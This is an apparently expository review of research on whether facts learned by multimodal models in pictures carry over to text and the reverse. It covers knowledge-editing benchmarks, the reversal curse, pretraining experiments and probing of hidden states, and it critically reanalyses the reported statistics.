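Facts transfer between pictures and words more easily in a different kind of test. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people and made 100 pictures and 100 written descriptions of each. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, which can read images but not draw them, to name each person using either the pictures or the descriptions alone. They then tested it with a new picture and a new description of each person.

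In some versions, the model also learned each person's favorite number. When trained on pictures, these versions named everyone correctly from new pictures and 62–68% of people from descriptions. When trained on descriptions, they named everyone correctly from new descriptions but only 35–36% of people from pictures. Guessing among 100 people would be right about 1% of the time, so a good deal of the learning carried over, more from pictures to words than from words to pictures.

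Larger Gemma models learned more in both forms, but the proportion that carried over from one to the other hardly changed. Telling the model to recall what it had learned in the other form made no clear difference. Extra practice at captioning portraits like those in the test helped, but practice with ordinary photographs did not.

A model learned to name people from descriptions and to give a person's favorite number from the name. It rarely combined the two steps, finding the number from a description only 11% of the time. When the first step used pictures instead, the model found the number from a picture 65% of the time.

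Other studies have found that facts transfer poorly between images and text in both directions. In *MMKU-Bench* (2026), models that learned an updated fact with images did much worse when they had to answer in text alone. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) found that few facts edited in text showed up in the pictures the models generated.

### 350 facts that appear only in pictures

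Gemma always had to produce names it had practiced writing. Knowledge Transfer Probing, a test from October 2026, instead tests a model on facts it has only drawn. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented 350 facts, 50 in each of seven categories, such as the shape of a badge, the larger of two countries on a map and the title of a book.

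Each fact has about 25 training pictures. One picture shows a jersey with the number 10, and its caption is a request for a picture of Arvenbrock's jersey. The caption doesn't include the number. After training, the model has to answer "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" in text, without a picture.

The researchers tested BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 and the in-house model GLM-Omni. They added 10,000 unrelated text questions to the training to familiarize the models with the answer format. A vision model judged the pictures.

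If A_vis is the share of facts that a model draws correctly and A_text is the share it states correctly, the access gap is

Δ = A_vis − A_text.

SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of the 50 jersey numbers correctly and stated none of them, so its gap was 88% − 0% = 88 percentage points. The table gives all the results after training on pictures, in percent, with the score for pictures before the score for words:

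| Category | Guessing | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Font color | 16.7 | 20 / 14 | 70 / 16 | 32 / 20 |
| Number of items | 25.0 | 42 / 14 | 46 / 24 | 34 / 32 |
| Badge shape | 20.0 | 58 / 10 | 88 / 20 | 98 / 20 |
| Larger country | 50.0 | 60 / 24 | 24 / 40 | 98 / 68 |
| Flag stripes | 0.0 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Jersey number | 0.0 | 4 / 0 | 72 / 2 | 88 / 0 |
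| Book title | 0.0 | 36 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| Average | 16.0 | 31.4 / 8.9 | 54.0 / 14.6 | 61.1 / 20.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passed directly from pictures to words, but the evidence for that is thin at this stage. BAGEL and GLM-Omni scored below the guessing level on average. SenseNova-U1's clearest success was naming the larger country 34 times out of 50, when guessing would give 25. Guessing would do that well about once in 130 tries, but three models were tested on four categories in which guessing can work, so there were 12 chances for such a result.

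The comparison also favors pictures somewhat, because the researchers tested drawing with captions from the training set but used new questions for text. A model could therefore do well at drawing partly by remembering what went with a familiar caption. This can't easily explain an 88-point gap, but it could inflate the smaller ones.

### Practice questions about other facts

Li and colleagues next tried to teach the models to put what they had drawn into words. They split each category in half. For 25 of the 50 entities, they added ten written questions and answers each, which they call textual alignment. In another condition, interleaved alignment, they also added responses in which the model reasons briefly, generates a picture of the jersey, reads the number from it and then answers. They tested the models on the other 25 entities, which still had only their pictures.

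These are the average scores in words, in percent. In the last column, the models could also draw a picture during the test:

| Model | Pictures only | Textual alignment | Interleaved alignment | Interleaved, drawing first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BAGEL | 8.9 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| GLM-Omni | 14.6 | 12.6 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

Li and colleagues put the scores side by side, but the picture-only scores in the first column cover all 50 entities in each category, while the aligned scores cover only the 25 held-out ones. BAGEL's 14% on colors shows this, because it equals seven out of 50 but would be 3.5 out of 25. Picture-only scores for the 25 held-out entities would make a fairer baseline.

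With 25 questions per category, each answer is worth four percentage points. Two separate scores near 50% would have to differ by nearly 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Some of the gains are that large. SenseNova-U1 scored 20% on badge shapes after training on pictures and 68% after textual alignment, a gain too large to attribute to the choice of entities. GLM-Omni scored 12% on shapes with textual alignment and 64% with interleaved alignment.

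Li and colleagues also report that interleaved alignment beat textual alignment on average in all three models. Only the difference for GLM-Omni is convincing, at 25 out of 175 questions. The difference was three questions for BAGEL and one for SenseNova-U1.

BAGEL's improvement may not have come from the pictures. Before alignment, it named the larger country only 24% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably neither of the two countries. After alignment it scored 52% and then 56%. Learning to answer with one of the two countries would be enough to explain this, and BAGEL's average of 17.1% is about what guessing would give.

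Accuracy on jersey numbers and book titles did not improve for the held-out entities. All three models still scored zero, although after textual alignment they answered 72% of the number questions and 76–96% of the title questions correctly for entities they had practiced. SenseNova-U1 had drawn most of the numbers and titles correctly, but it rarely drew colors, item counts or flag stripes correctly, so it had little correct knowledge of those to express in words. A badge has one of only five shapes, so a weak link between the name and the picture might be enough to choose the right one, while writing out a title takes much more information.

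### Learning to draw the answer

GLM-Omni's gain seems to have depended on being trained to generate the images in the interleaved examples. A loss measures how far a model's output is from the target, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Li and colleagues kept the same interleaved examples but removed the loss on the images. GLM-Omni still received the images as input, but these examples no longer trained it to generate them.

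Its average fell from 26.9% to 13.7%, or from 47 correct answers to 24. Textual alignment alone had produced 22. The result comes from only one model, but the drop is large and rules out extra text in the interleaved examples as the main cause of the gain.

Letting the models draw during the test helped further. In this method, called visual chain of thought, a model generates an image while reasoning and uses it to reach a text answer. When SenseNova-U1 answered directly, it gave Dulmark's jersey number as 69. When it drew the jersey first, the picture showed the correct number, 31, and it gave that answer. Telling ChatGPT-5 to visualize a film poster had not worked nearly as well, but it had no picture to read.

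Every model had scored zero on jersey numbers, but now BAGEL got one of 25 right, SenseNova-U1 five and GLM-Omni nine. With 100 possible numbers, nine right answers are too many to put down to luck. The models must have stored at least some of the numbers in a form they could use for drawing but not for answering directly.

Even so, SenseNova-U1 scored only five out of 25 (20%), far below its 88% in the picture test. It may have drawn the jerseys less accurately without a familiar caption, or it may have misread its own pictures. Scoring the pictures it made while reasoning would show which.

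### The chance of a right answer after a right picture

Li and colleagues also checked whether a model was more likely to state a fact if it could draw it. They write P(T | I) for the probability of a correct text answer given a correct image, and P(T | ¬I) for the probability when the image is wrong. The model answered and drew separately, so it couldn't copy the answer from its picture. Their percentages imply these counts for the 175 held-out facts after interleaved alignment:

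| Model | Both | Picture only | Words only | Neither | P(T \| I) | P(T \| ¬I) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BAGEL | 15 | 31 | 15 | 114 | 32.6% | 11.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 25 | 55 | 22 | 73 | 31.3% | 23.2% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 44 | 56 | 6 | 69 | 44.0% | 8.0% |

For SenseNova-U1, P(T | I) is 44 / (44 + 56) = 44%. The model correctly stated fewer than half of the facts it drew correctly, but it did much better on these than on the facts it drew incorrectly.

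Of SenseNova-U1's 50 right answers in words, 45 were about badge shapes or country sizes, the categories it also drew best. The same pattern would appear if some categories were easy in both forms and others were hard in both, even if individual facts had no connection. So it doesn't show that drawing a particular badge correctly makes the model more likely to describe that badge correctly. Comparing facts within a single category would be more informative.

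### Damage from fine-tuning

The models may fail in words because training on pictures damaged their ability to answer questions. Wei, Munir and Marculescu found that unified multimodal models can lose abilities in one modality while learning a task in another (*Mitigating Intra- and Inter-modal Forgetting in Continual Learning of Unified Multimodal Models*).

General damage doesn't explain the portrait results, though. After learning the portraits, Janus-Pro's score on tinyMMLU, a short version of an exam benchmark, rose from 44.9% to 46.7%, and Harmon's rose from 43.0% to 45.7%. Aerni and colleagues also gave Harmon control questions that replaced each name with a written description of the portrait, with the key attributes in German. Harmon did much better than guessing on these, so it could still handle the question format, although its text skills were weak to begin with.

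Models can also fail without having forgotten anything. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes models trained on rendered scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed one color or shape from the captions and questions but left it in the drawing data. The models then answered questions about that color or shape no better than models trained without it entirely, even though the questions came with a picture.

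Still, when the researchers put the missing concept back into the training, models that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had not. Their accuracy over the next 2,000 training steps was 13 to 27 points higher on average.

### One-directional learning and the reversal curse

Language models have a similar problem with text alone. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. Models can easily reverse such a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem is recalling it from training.

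The jersey test is not a true reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a reversal as learning a relation from A to B and then having to produce A from B. Li and colleagues' models learned to produce a picture of a 10 from the name Arvenbrock, and the question also starts from that name, so only the form of the answer changes. A true reversal would show the jersey without the name and ask whose it is. Aerni and colleagues also distinguish modal aphasia from the reversal curse, but they suspect a similar cause, which is that training contains many examples of one kind of output and few of the other.

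Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence about that cause. Some training methods hide words and make the model fill them in, which can fix the reversal curse. The researchers tried never hiding the item that the model would later have to recall, so the model saw it many times but never had to predict it. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check.

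This fits the experiments with pictures well. Gemma was trained to write the names it later had to recall, and many of them carried over from pictures to descriptions. Janus-Pro and SenseNova-U1 were trained to produce their facts only as parts of an image, so Janus-Pro never had to write "red" after "Halsey Welson" during training, and SenseNova-U1 never had to write "10" after "Arvenbrock".

Even within text, a model can learn a fact in one form and fail to use it in another. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. A model could recite a person's biography but fail to answer a question about their birthplace. A 2023 companion paper with the same main title reports that fine-tuning on questions about half of the people gave only 9.7% accuracy on the other half when each person had one biography. When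 each person had five differently worded biographies with shuffled sentences, accuracy exceeded 96%.

### Separate storage

Failure in words, then, doesn't prove that a model stores visual facts separately. BAGEL may well do so, because it has separate parameters for understanding and generation. But Janus-Pro also failed, and it used the same backbone for both its portraits and its answers, so the failure doesn't require separate parameters.

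A single network could still store one fact as separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even when training fixed the reversal curse, the model seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests that models represent the same concept inconsistently, which could happen across modalities too. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), changing a model's internal states along a direction for camera angle clearly altered its pictures but never changed the word it predicted next. Directions for some other concepts affected both pictures and text.

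Wen and colleagues found a related split when they tried to make Gemma forget names it had learned from pictures. They retrained it on descriptions paired with the wrong names. Its accuracy fell a lot on descriptions but only a little on pictures. This suggests that the model gets from a description to a name and from a picture to a name by at least partly separate routes, although both routes might lead to the same stored information about the person.

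Lack of practice is probably the simplest explanation for most of the results. It accounts for the near-chance scores after training on pictures, and for SenseNova-U1's improvement on badge shapes after it practiced on other badges. It explains the jersey-number results less well, because the models practiced on 25 jerseys and still scored zero on the rest.

But 25 practice jerseys may be far too few. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people, 50,000 in all, into the original training, their model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Repeating the jersey test with thousands of practice jerseys would show whether the models can't recall the numbers when asked in words or just needed more examples.

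## Facts learned or edited in words and tested in pictures

Janus-Pro and SenseNova-U1 learned facts by drawing them and could rarely state them afterwards. Other researchers have tried the reverse, teaching a model a fact in words and then asking for a picture. One way to do this is knowledge editing, which changes a specific fact in a trained model without retraining all of it. For example, researchers can adjust a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, until the model completes "The color of the apple is" with "blue". If the model uses the same information when it draws, it should now draw a blue apple when asked for a picture of an apple.

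### How researchers edit a fact

Many editing methods first find the layers of the network that contribute most to an answer. They then calculate a small change to the weights in those layers that makes the new answer the most likely one. Let θ(k) be the original model's answers about a fact k, and θ′(k) the edited model's answers. A good edit meets two conditions:

θ′(k) ≠ θ(k), and θ′(k′) ≈ θ(k′) for every other fact k′.

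The second condition is hard to meet because the same weights help produce many different answers. A good edit should also hold when the prompt is reworded. If a model completes the original sentence with "blue" but still writes about red apples in a story, the edit has changed little beyond its response to that one prompt.

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (June 2026) introduced UniKE, a benchmark with 2,971 edits. Of these, 964 change an attribute (color, material, shape, size or pattern) and 2,007 change a relation, such as where a building is or what job a person has. The researchers used three editing methods (MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit) on three open models (Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2). Each model has a language part that steers a diffusion generator, and the edits changed only some of the language part's layers.

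The picture prompts never reveal the old or the new answer. One edit changes a peacock's plumage from its usual eyespots to a floral pattern, and the prompt asks only for a studio photo of a peacock against a white backdrop. Attribute edits have up to four prompts of increasing difficulty:

1. The object on its own.
2. The object in a realistic setting, such as a peacock in a sunlit garden.
3. The object in a scene with several others.
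4. Something made from the object or inspired by it, such as a peacock-themed scarf. If tomatoes are blue, tomato sauce should be blue too.

With one prompt for each relation edit, there are 5,535 tests. The vision model Qwen3-VL judged whether each picture met a written criterion, for example that the sauce in the bowl must be blue.

### Blue in words, red in the picture

Few of the edits showed up in the pictures. These are the results for PMET, in percent. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the model wrote out some reasoning before drawing:

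| Model | New answer in text | Correct picture | New fact stated in reasoning | Correct picture after reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

The paper's summary contrasts a text score of about 92% with a best picture score of 18.5%, but these figures come from different models and different sets of edits. With AlphaEdit, OmniGen2 scored about 92% in text and 13.2% in pictures on relation edits alone. BLIP3o-4B scored 76.3% in text and 18.5% in pictures on both kinds of edit, a gap of about 58 points.

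The 18.5% also seems to leave out the harder prompts. It matches 549 correct pictures out of 2,966, the sum of the 2,007 relation edits and the 959 first-level attribute prompts. The attribute scores in the main results all fit a total of 959 as well. Including the other levels would probably lower the picture scores, because accuracy after reasoning fell by 35–40% from the first level to the later ones.

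The text scores, on the other hand, are probably too generous, because the researchers checked only the first token of each answer. If the new pattern is "polka dots", a model that starts the phrase correctly gets credit whatever it writes next. This matters less for one-word answers such as "blue" than for the longer names in some relation edits. The rule could also reject a good answer that begins with a different word.

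A bigger problem is that the main text test used the same kind of direct statement as the edit. When the text prompt put the object in a realistic setting, the success rate fell by roughly 70%, even though the prompt still named both the object and the attribute. Many edits failed to carry over to new wording even within text, so it's less surprising that they didn't carry over to pictures. The models stated a little over half of the facts in their reasoning, which is a better estimate of how much they could recall outside the original sentence.

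The main results also lack two useful controls. One is a picture score for the unedited models, since some pictures might have met the criterion without the edit. The other is a score for prompts that state the new fact outright, which would show whether a model can draw a cube-shaped watermelon at all. Shape edits were the hardest attribute edits to show in pictures. Edits to who created something were among the hardest relation edits, perhaps because a picture rarely shows who made an object. Edits to people's jobs did better, since a uniform or a tool can make a job visible.

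Finally, the researchers applied the edits one after another to the same model. Later edits could have interfered with earlier ones, so restoring the original model after each edit might have given better results in both text and pictures.

### Stating the fact before drawing

In the reasoning test, the edited model first had to recall the relevant fact, connect it to the subject of the picture and describe how the subject should look. The image generator then received this description along with the original prompt. The researchers did not supply the answer, so a model that recalled the old fact would pass it on to the generator.

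This raised Ovis-U1's picture score by 18.6 points with PMET, the largest gain in the study. BLIP3o-4B gained only 0.8 points with the same method, and its score on relation edits fell slightly. OmniGen2 gained 4.6 points with PMET and 6.4 with AlphaEdit.

Reasoning makes the task easier by putting the missing fact into the prompt. The generator no longer needs to have stored the edited fact, because the prompt now includes the peacock's floral pattern. Reasoning helped BAGEL draw "I Have a Dream" in the same way.

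Even so, many facts that the models stated didn't appear in their pictures. Ovis-U1 stated the new fact in 53.6% of cases and drew it in 28.3%, so at most about half of the facts it stated also appeared in its pictures. For BLIP3o-4B, the maximum is about a third. Forgetting the edit can't explain these failures, but poor drawing or errors by the judge could. The researchers also attribute them to the conditioning path, which they say weakens edits before they reach the generator.

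### Ten invented people

UniKE's edits may have been too narrow to count as learning a fact. UniSandbox, from *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (November 2025), sets a higher standard for learning a fact in text. The researchers invented ten people, including Kaelorix, a blond boy whose favorite fruit is strawberries and favorite flower is the sunflower. They fine-tuned models on 40 written questions and answers about each person, without pictures. They counted the training as successful only if the model then answered every question about the person's attributes correctly in text.

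In the main test, the model received a name and had to draw the person or their favorite fruit or flower. A portrait had to show the right skin color, hair color, gender and age group. In a reverse test, the model received a description of a person's attributes and had to draw a portrait of whoever matched them. To limit grading bias, a vision model first captioned each picture, and the caption alone was then compared with the correct answer.

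The published success rates match these counts:

| Model | Name to picture (of 30) | Attributes to portrait (of 20) |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLIP3o | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen-Image | 4 | 0 |
| Janus-Pro | 1 | 1 |
| BAGEL | 3 | 0 |
| BAGEL with reasoning | 19 | 3 |

BAGEL answered every question about these people correctly but drew only three of the 30 pictures correctly. Some of those three may have been luck, because a model without any information about Kaelorix might still draw strawberries. When BAGEL reasoned in text before drawing, it got 19 right. These results are much stronger evidence than UniKE's that a model can have a fact available in text and fail to use it in a picture, although they cover only ten people.

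The reverse test is harder to interpret. The training questions went from a name to an attribute, so the reversal curse may apply. If so, reasoning wouldn't help much, because the model couldn't recall the name in words either. BAGEL's improvement from zero to three out of 20 fits this explanation but could also be chance.

### When the answer is one step away

UniSandbox also tested the models on prompts that didn't depend on newly learned facts. One prompt asked for as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2. Another gave two rules, such as that one symbol stands for apples and another for bananas, and asked for the fruit that one of the symbols represented. Harder versions needed two or three steps. The symbol prompts came in pairs, and a model had to draw the right object for both, so always drawing apples would earn no credit.

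Without reasoning, BAGEL averaged 3% across these tasks and failed every pair of symbol prompts. With written reasoning, it averaged 51% and passed 75% of the easiest pairs. These prompts contained everything BAGEL needed except a short inference, so its failure to draw Kaelorix's strawberries may have little to do with where it stored the fact.

A score of zero on the symbols is surprisingly low, because drawing one of the two objects at random would pass about a quarter of the pairs. The grading rejected any picture that contained more than one kind of object, or any letters, numbers or symbols, so BAGEL may have failed by drawing both fruits or the symbol itself.

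The researchers then trained BAGEL to draw without first reasoning in writing. They collected 5,000 pictures that BAGEL had drawn after reasoning and then judged correct, removed the reasoning, and fine-tuned BAGEL to draw the pictures directly. On the easiest arithmetic prompts, its score without reasoning rose from 7% to 29%. For the symbols, they had to start with the easiest rules and gradually add harder ones, which raised the scores on the three levels from zero to 64%, 46% and 27%. When they started with the harder rules, BAGEL learned to draw the same object every time.

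### Unfamiliar objects and swapped names

Alongside GapEval, Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL on either understanding or generation, then tested both abilities. Unlike UniSandbox's text-only examples, their understanding examples paired a picture with a question such as "What is this object?", so training included images of what the model would later have to draw.

In the knowledge injection experiment, the models learned about 100 objects that were new to them. The researchers started with about 2,000 little-known landmarks, people, animals and plants, and kept only those that every model failed to recognize or draw. In the knowledge editing experiment, they swapped the names of about 50 pairs of common objects, so that a picture of a microwave oven, for example, had the label "rice cooker".

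Training on understanding had little effect on drawing, and vice versa, especially with the swapped names. Understanding training greatly improved understanding (the paper cites 0.62 for BAGEL and 0.56 for OmniGen2) but left drawing almost unchanged. For Show-o, training on drawing greatly improved drawing but left understanding almost unchanged. There was a little transfer with the unfamiliar objects.

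Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models store knowledge separately for the two tasks. The swapped names are weak evidence for that, because the drawing test also reverses the training. A model trained to write "rice cooker" when shown a microwave has to draw a microwave when given the words "rice cooker". The reversal curse could explain the failure even if both tasks used the same stored information. UniKE avoids this problem because both of its tests go from the apple to its color.

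Show-o's understanding score on the swapped names rose to about 0.8 within a few thousand steps, but its drawing score took much longer to approach that level. Stopping the test early could therefore make slow learning look like no learning. Training BAGEL on one task alone destroyed its ability to do the other, so the researchers had to mix in its standard training data for both tasks. As a result, BAGEL's scores are not a clean test of one-sided training.

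The drawing scores for unfamiliar objects use CLIP to measure how similar a picture is to a reference photograph, so comparing them with the share of right answers means little, as in GIR-Bench.

### More text, better pictures

In pretraining, by contrast, more text seems to improve a model's performance on image tasks. In August 2026, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reported experiments that trained models from scratch on 50 billion tokens of image data and between zero and 200 billion tokens of web text. The models got better at drawing and at answering questions about pictures as the amount of text grew. They also got better at generating images without any prompt, so the benefit can't come only from reading prompts more accurately.

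Training on image understanding also improved drawing. But training on image generation had little effect on language or most understanding tasks, making some slightly better and others slightly worse. The pattern was the same with four ways of encoding images.

They then tested the idea on models with 13.5 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Cutting the share of image-generation data from 25% to 5% and replacing it with text slightly raised the score on GenEval, a test of how well generated images match their prompts, from 0.467 to 0.482. The diffusion loss got slightly worse, rising from 0.261 to 0.272. These differences are small and come from only one run of each recipe, but the model needed surprisingly little image-generation data.

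Another result in the same study suggests that at least part of the benefit came from something other than facts in the text. The researchers replaced the web text with nonsense in which every word was a single letter repeated a few times, and this reduced the loss on images more than real web text did. The nonsense contains no facts, so image generation can improve without the model using knowledge from the text. The researchers suggest that very simple text leaves more of the network's capacity for images. That wouldn't explain why the nonsense also beat training with no text at all, so the text must help in some other way too.

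### Models that have never drawn yellow

To control exactly what the models learned, the researchers also trained them on rendered scenes of simple objects. In these scenes, first practicing drawing a color helped models learn to answer questions about it. For the opposite test, the researchers removed a concept such as yellow from the drawing data but kept it in the captions and questions. A control model never encountered yellow in either. The researchers then asked each model for 100 pictures that required the missing concept.

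| Missing concept | Learned in words and pictures, tested by drawing | Learned by drawing, tested with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Color | No transfer | No transfer |
| Shape | No transfer | No transfer |
| Spatial relation | Some transfer | Almost none |
| Size | Some transfer | Almost none |
| Number of objects | Some transfer | Slight transfer |

A model that had read and answered questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than the control. When the researchers put yellow back into the training, its earlier experience didn't help it learn to draw yellow faster. The benefit for shapes was small.

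Relations and numbers may transfer from words to pictures more easily than colors because the model can build them from things it has already drawn. It has drawn objects in front of and to the left of others, so it may need only to learn what "front-left" means. It can't build yellow from red and blue objects in the same way.

The yellow result is a poor explanation for the missing blue apple, because the scene model had never produced a yellow object, whereas Ovis-U1 and BLIP3o-4B had presumably drawn many blue things before they were edited. Those two models had to connect "apple" with a color they could already draw.

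### Why a skill can cross when a fact does not

The pretraining and editing results are compatible because they test different things. GenEval mostly checks whether a picture contains the objects, colors and positions specified in its prompt. A model trained on more text may be better at working out which object a color belongs to, which helps with thousands of prompts. In the edited apple test, the prompt doesn't mention blue, so the model has to recall the color.

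The training also differs. In joint pretraining, the model is trained to generate text and images together, and errors in its images can change layers that both tasks use. An edit to make the model write "blue" involves no image training and only has to change the next word, so nothing in the procedure favors a change that the image generator can use.

Average scores can also hide the difference between drawing better and drawing facts learned from text. A model's drawing score could rise by several points because it handles positions better, even if no fact it read appears in its pictures. The pretraining study didn't add invented facts to the text and later ask for drawings of them, so it doesn't show how often facts learned from text appear in pictures.

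Facts from pretraining do often appear in the pictures a model generates. BAGEL correctly drew 58.5% of GapEval's world knowledge items from indirect descriptions. But its training data may have included captioned pictures of the same animals and landmarks, so this result doesn't show that it learned the facts from text.

Reasoning connects the two results because once the model has written that Kaelorix likes strawberries, it only has to follow a prompt to draw them. BAGEL could already follow prompts, which is probably why its score rose so much without further training.

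### Where controlled studies disagree

Other experiments have found much more transfer than GapEval did. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) taught a model 56 new concepts through either understanding or generation, with 480 training steps each way. Training on understanding improved generation by 54% as much as training on generation directly, while training on generation improved understanding by 36% as much as direct training. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that transfer is stronger in one direction. The pretraining study did find a difference, but it used far more data and different concepts.

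Measured transfer also depends on whether the model has to choose an answer or produce one. In one condition of the concept study, accuracy at choosing the right name from four options rose from about 25% to 90%, but the model couldn't produce the name without seeing the options. A study that used only multiple-choice questions would therefore report excellent transfer and miss this failure. Li and colleagues also found uneven transfer from drawing to text.

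The studies also define "understanding" differently. In UniSandbox it meant text alone, while in GapEval and the experiments with rendered scenes it included pictures. A model that learns a new object from labelled photographs has seen its shape and color, so it has more information about the object than a model that has only read a description. High transfer from labelled pictures therefore doesn't contradict low transfer from edited text. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that transfer also depends on a model's architecture and size, how it represents images, and its mix of training data.

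In both UniKE and UniSandbox, BLIP3o models drew the most facts without reasoning. Their architecture uses learned queries, extra inputs that collect information from the language part and pass it to the image generator. UniSandbox converted the queries' internal states into words and found that words for a person's favorite fruit became more likely in the later queries, as if the model had looked up the answer before drawing it. But in UniSandbox's name test, BLIP3o beat Qwen-Image by only two pictures out of 30. In UniKE, BLIP3o had a clear lead without reasoning, but Ovis-U1 overtook it when the models wrote out the facts first.

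## What measurements inside the models show

Training and editing experiments show that facts often don't transfer between text and images, but they don't show where inside a model the failure happens. To find out, researchers measure and change hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes an input.

A token passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and has a new hidden state after each one. In every layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a block called an MLP then processes each token separately. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as which animal is in a picture. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the animal, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene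 by changing a hidden state while the model is running and checking whether its answer changes. In one kind of intervention, called patching, they replace a hidden state with one from another run or layer.

There are three main explanations for why a model gets a fact right in one modality and wrong in another. The model might represent the fact differently in text and in images. It might recognize the subject of a question too late, or too weakly, to retrieve the fact. Or the fact might be present in the model's language component but get lost on the conditioning path to the image generator. More than one of these could be true of the same model.

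### Do words and pictures look alike inside a model?

Models that answered REST's typed and pictured questions more consistently also tended to represent words and pictures more similarly. Van Sprang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and gave open models each photo, its label as typed text, and a picture of the written label. They averaged the hidden states for each input into one vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each model's score was how often a photo's vector was closer to its own label's vector than to any other label's, measured at the model's best layer.

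The correlation is based on at most 11 models, which range from very weak to strong. A more capable model would probably do better on both measures even if neither affected the other. Van Sprang and colleagues leave the question of cause open and suggest training a model to make its representations more similar, then checking whether its answers become more consistent.

Similarity can also be misleading. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) replaced the image tokens in 13 models with random noise. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points, but four standard measures of similarity between image and text hidden states did not reliably reflect the loss. This was mainly because image and text tokens pass through the same MLPs, which push them toward the same few directions whatever they contain. REST's score is less vulnerable to this, because a direction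 shared by every input wouldn't help match a photo of a dog to "dog" rather than to another label.

Many unified models encode a picture one way to answer questions about it and another way to generate images. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared the two encodings in six models, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one small detail. For each pair, they made a control picture with an equally large change in pixel values in the same area. In all six models, the generation encoding responded more strongly to the meaningful change, relative to the control, whether the change was to an object, an attribute, a count or a relation.

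A strong reaction to a change doesn't mean that a model could name it. But Ru and colleagues also trained models to use the generation encoding when answering questions. In all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, these models scored higher than versions trained on the same data without the encoding, so the encoding contained useful details that the models had not been using. Those details came from pictures given to the models, not from memory.

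### Recognizing the subject too late

Suppose a model sees a photo of the Perito Moreno Glacier and has to name the country it is in. It must recognize the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. Earlier research found that language models retrieve facts about a named subject largely in the MLPs in their early layers. If a model recognizes the glacier only in its middle layers, the early layers that would have retrieved the fact have already run.

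Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested this idea on 14 models. Each model first had to name the subject of a picture, and the researchers discarded the question if it was wrong. They then asked for a fact about the subject and compared the result with a text version that named it. Where a model had been built from an existing language model, that original language model answered the text version. These are some of the results, in percent:

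| Model | Name in text | Picture | Name, reasoning first | Picture, reasoning first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures. With 1,000 questions per model, some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but the LLaVA models' drops are too large to be chance. Training on images may instead have caused them by damaging the language model's memory in general. Giving the LLaVA models the names in text after that training would have tested this.

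Measurements inside the models give better support for late recognition. Venhoff and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object was in a picture. In three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or no accuracy with pictures, the probes did well from the early layers on.

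The researchers then copied the original language model's early MLP outputs for the subject's name into each LLaVA model, using questions that the LLaVA model had got wrong and the language model had got right. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. The comparison favors their method, because they chose the position most likely to move the LLaVA model toward the language model's answer, which was correct for all of these questions. The copied outputs may also have contained the fact the question asked about. The result therefore shows that the later layers could use the missing information, but it doesn't show that late recognition was the only reason the information was missing.

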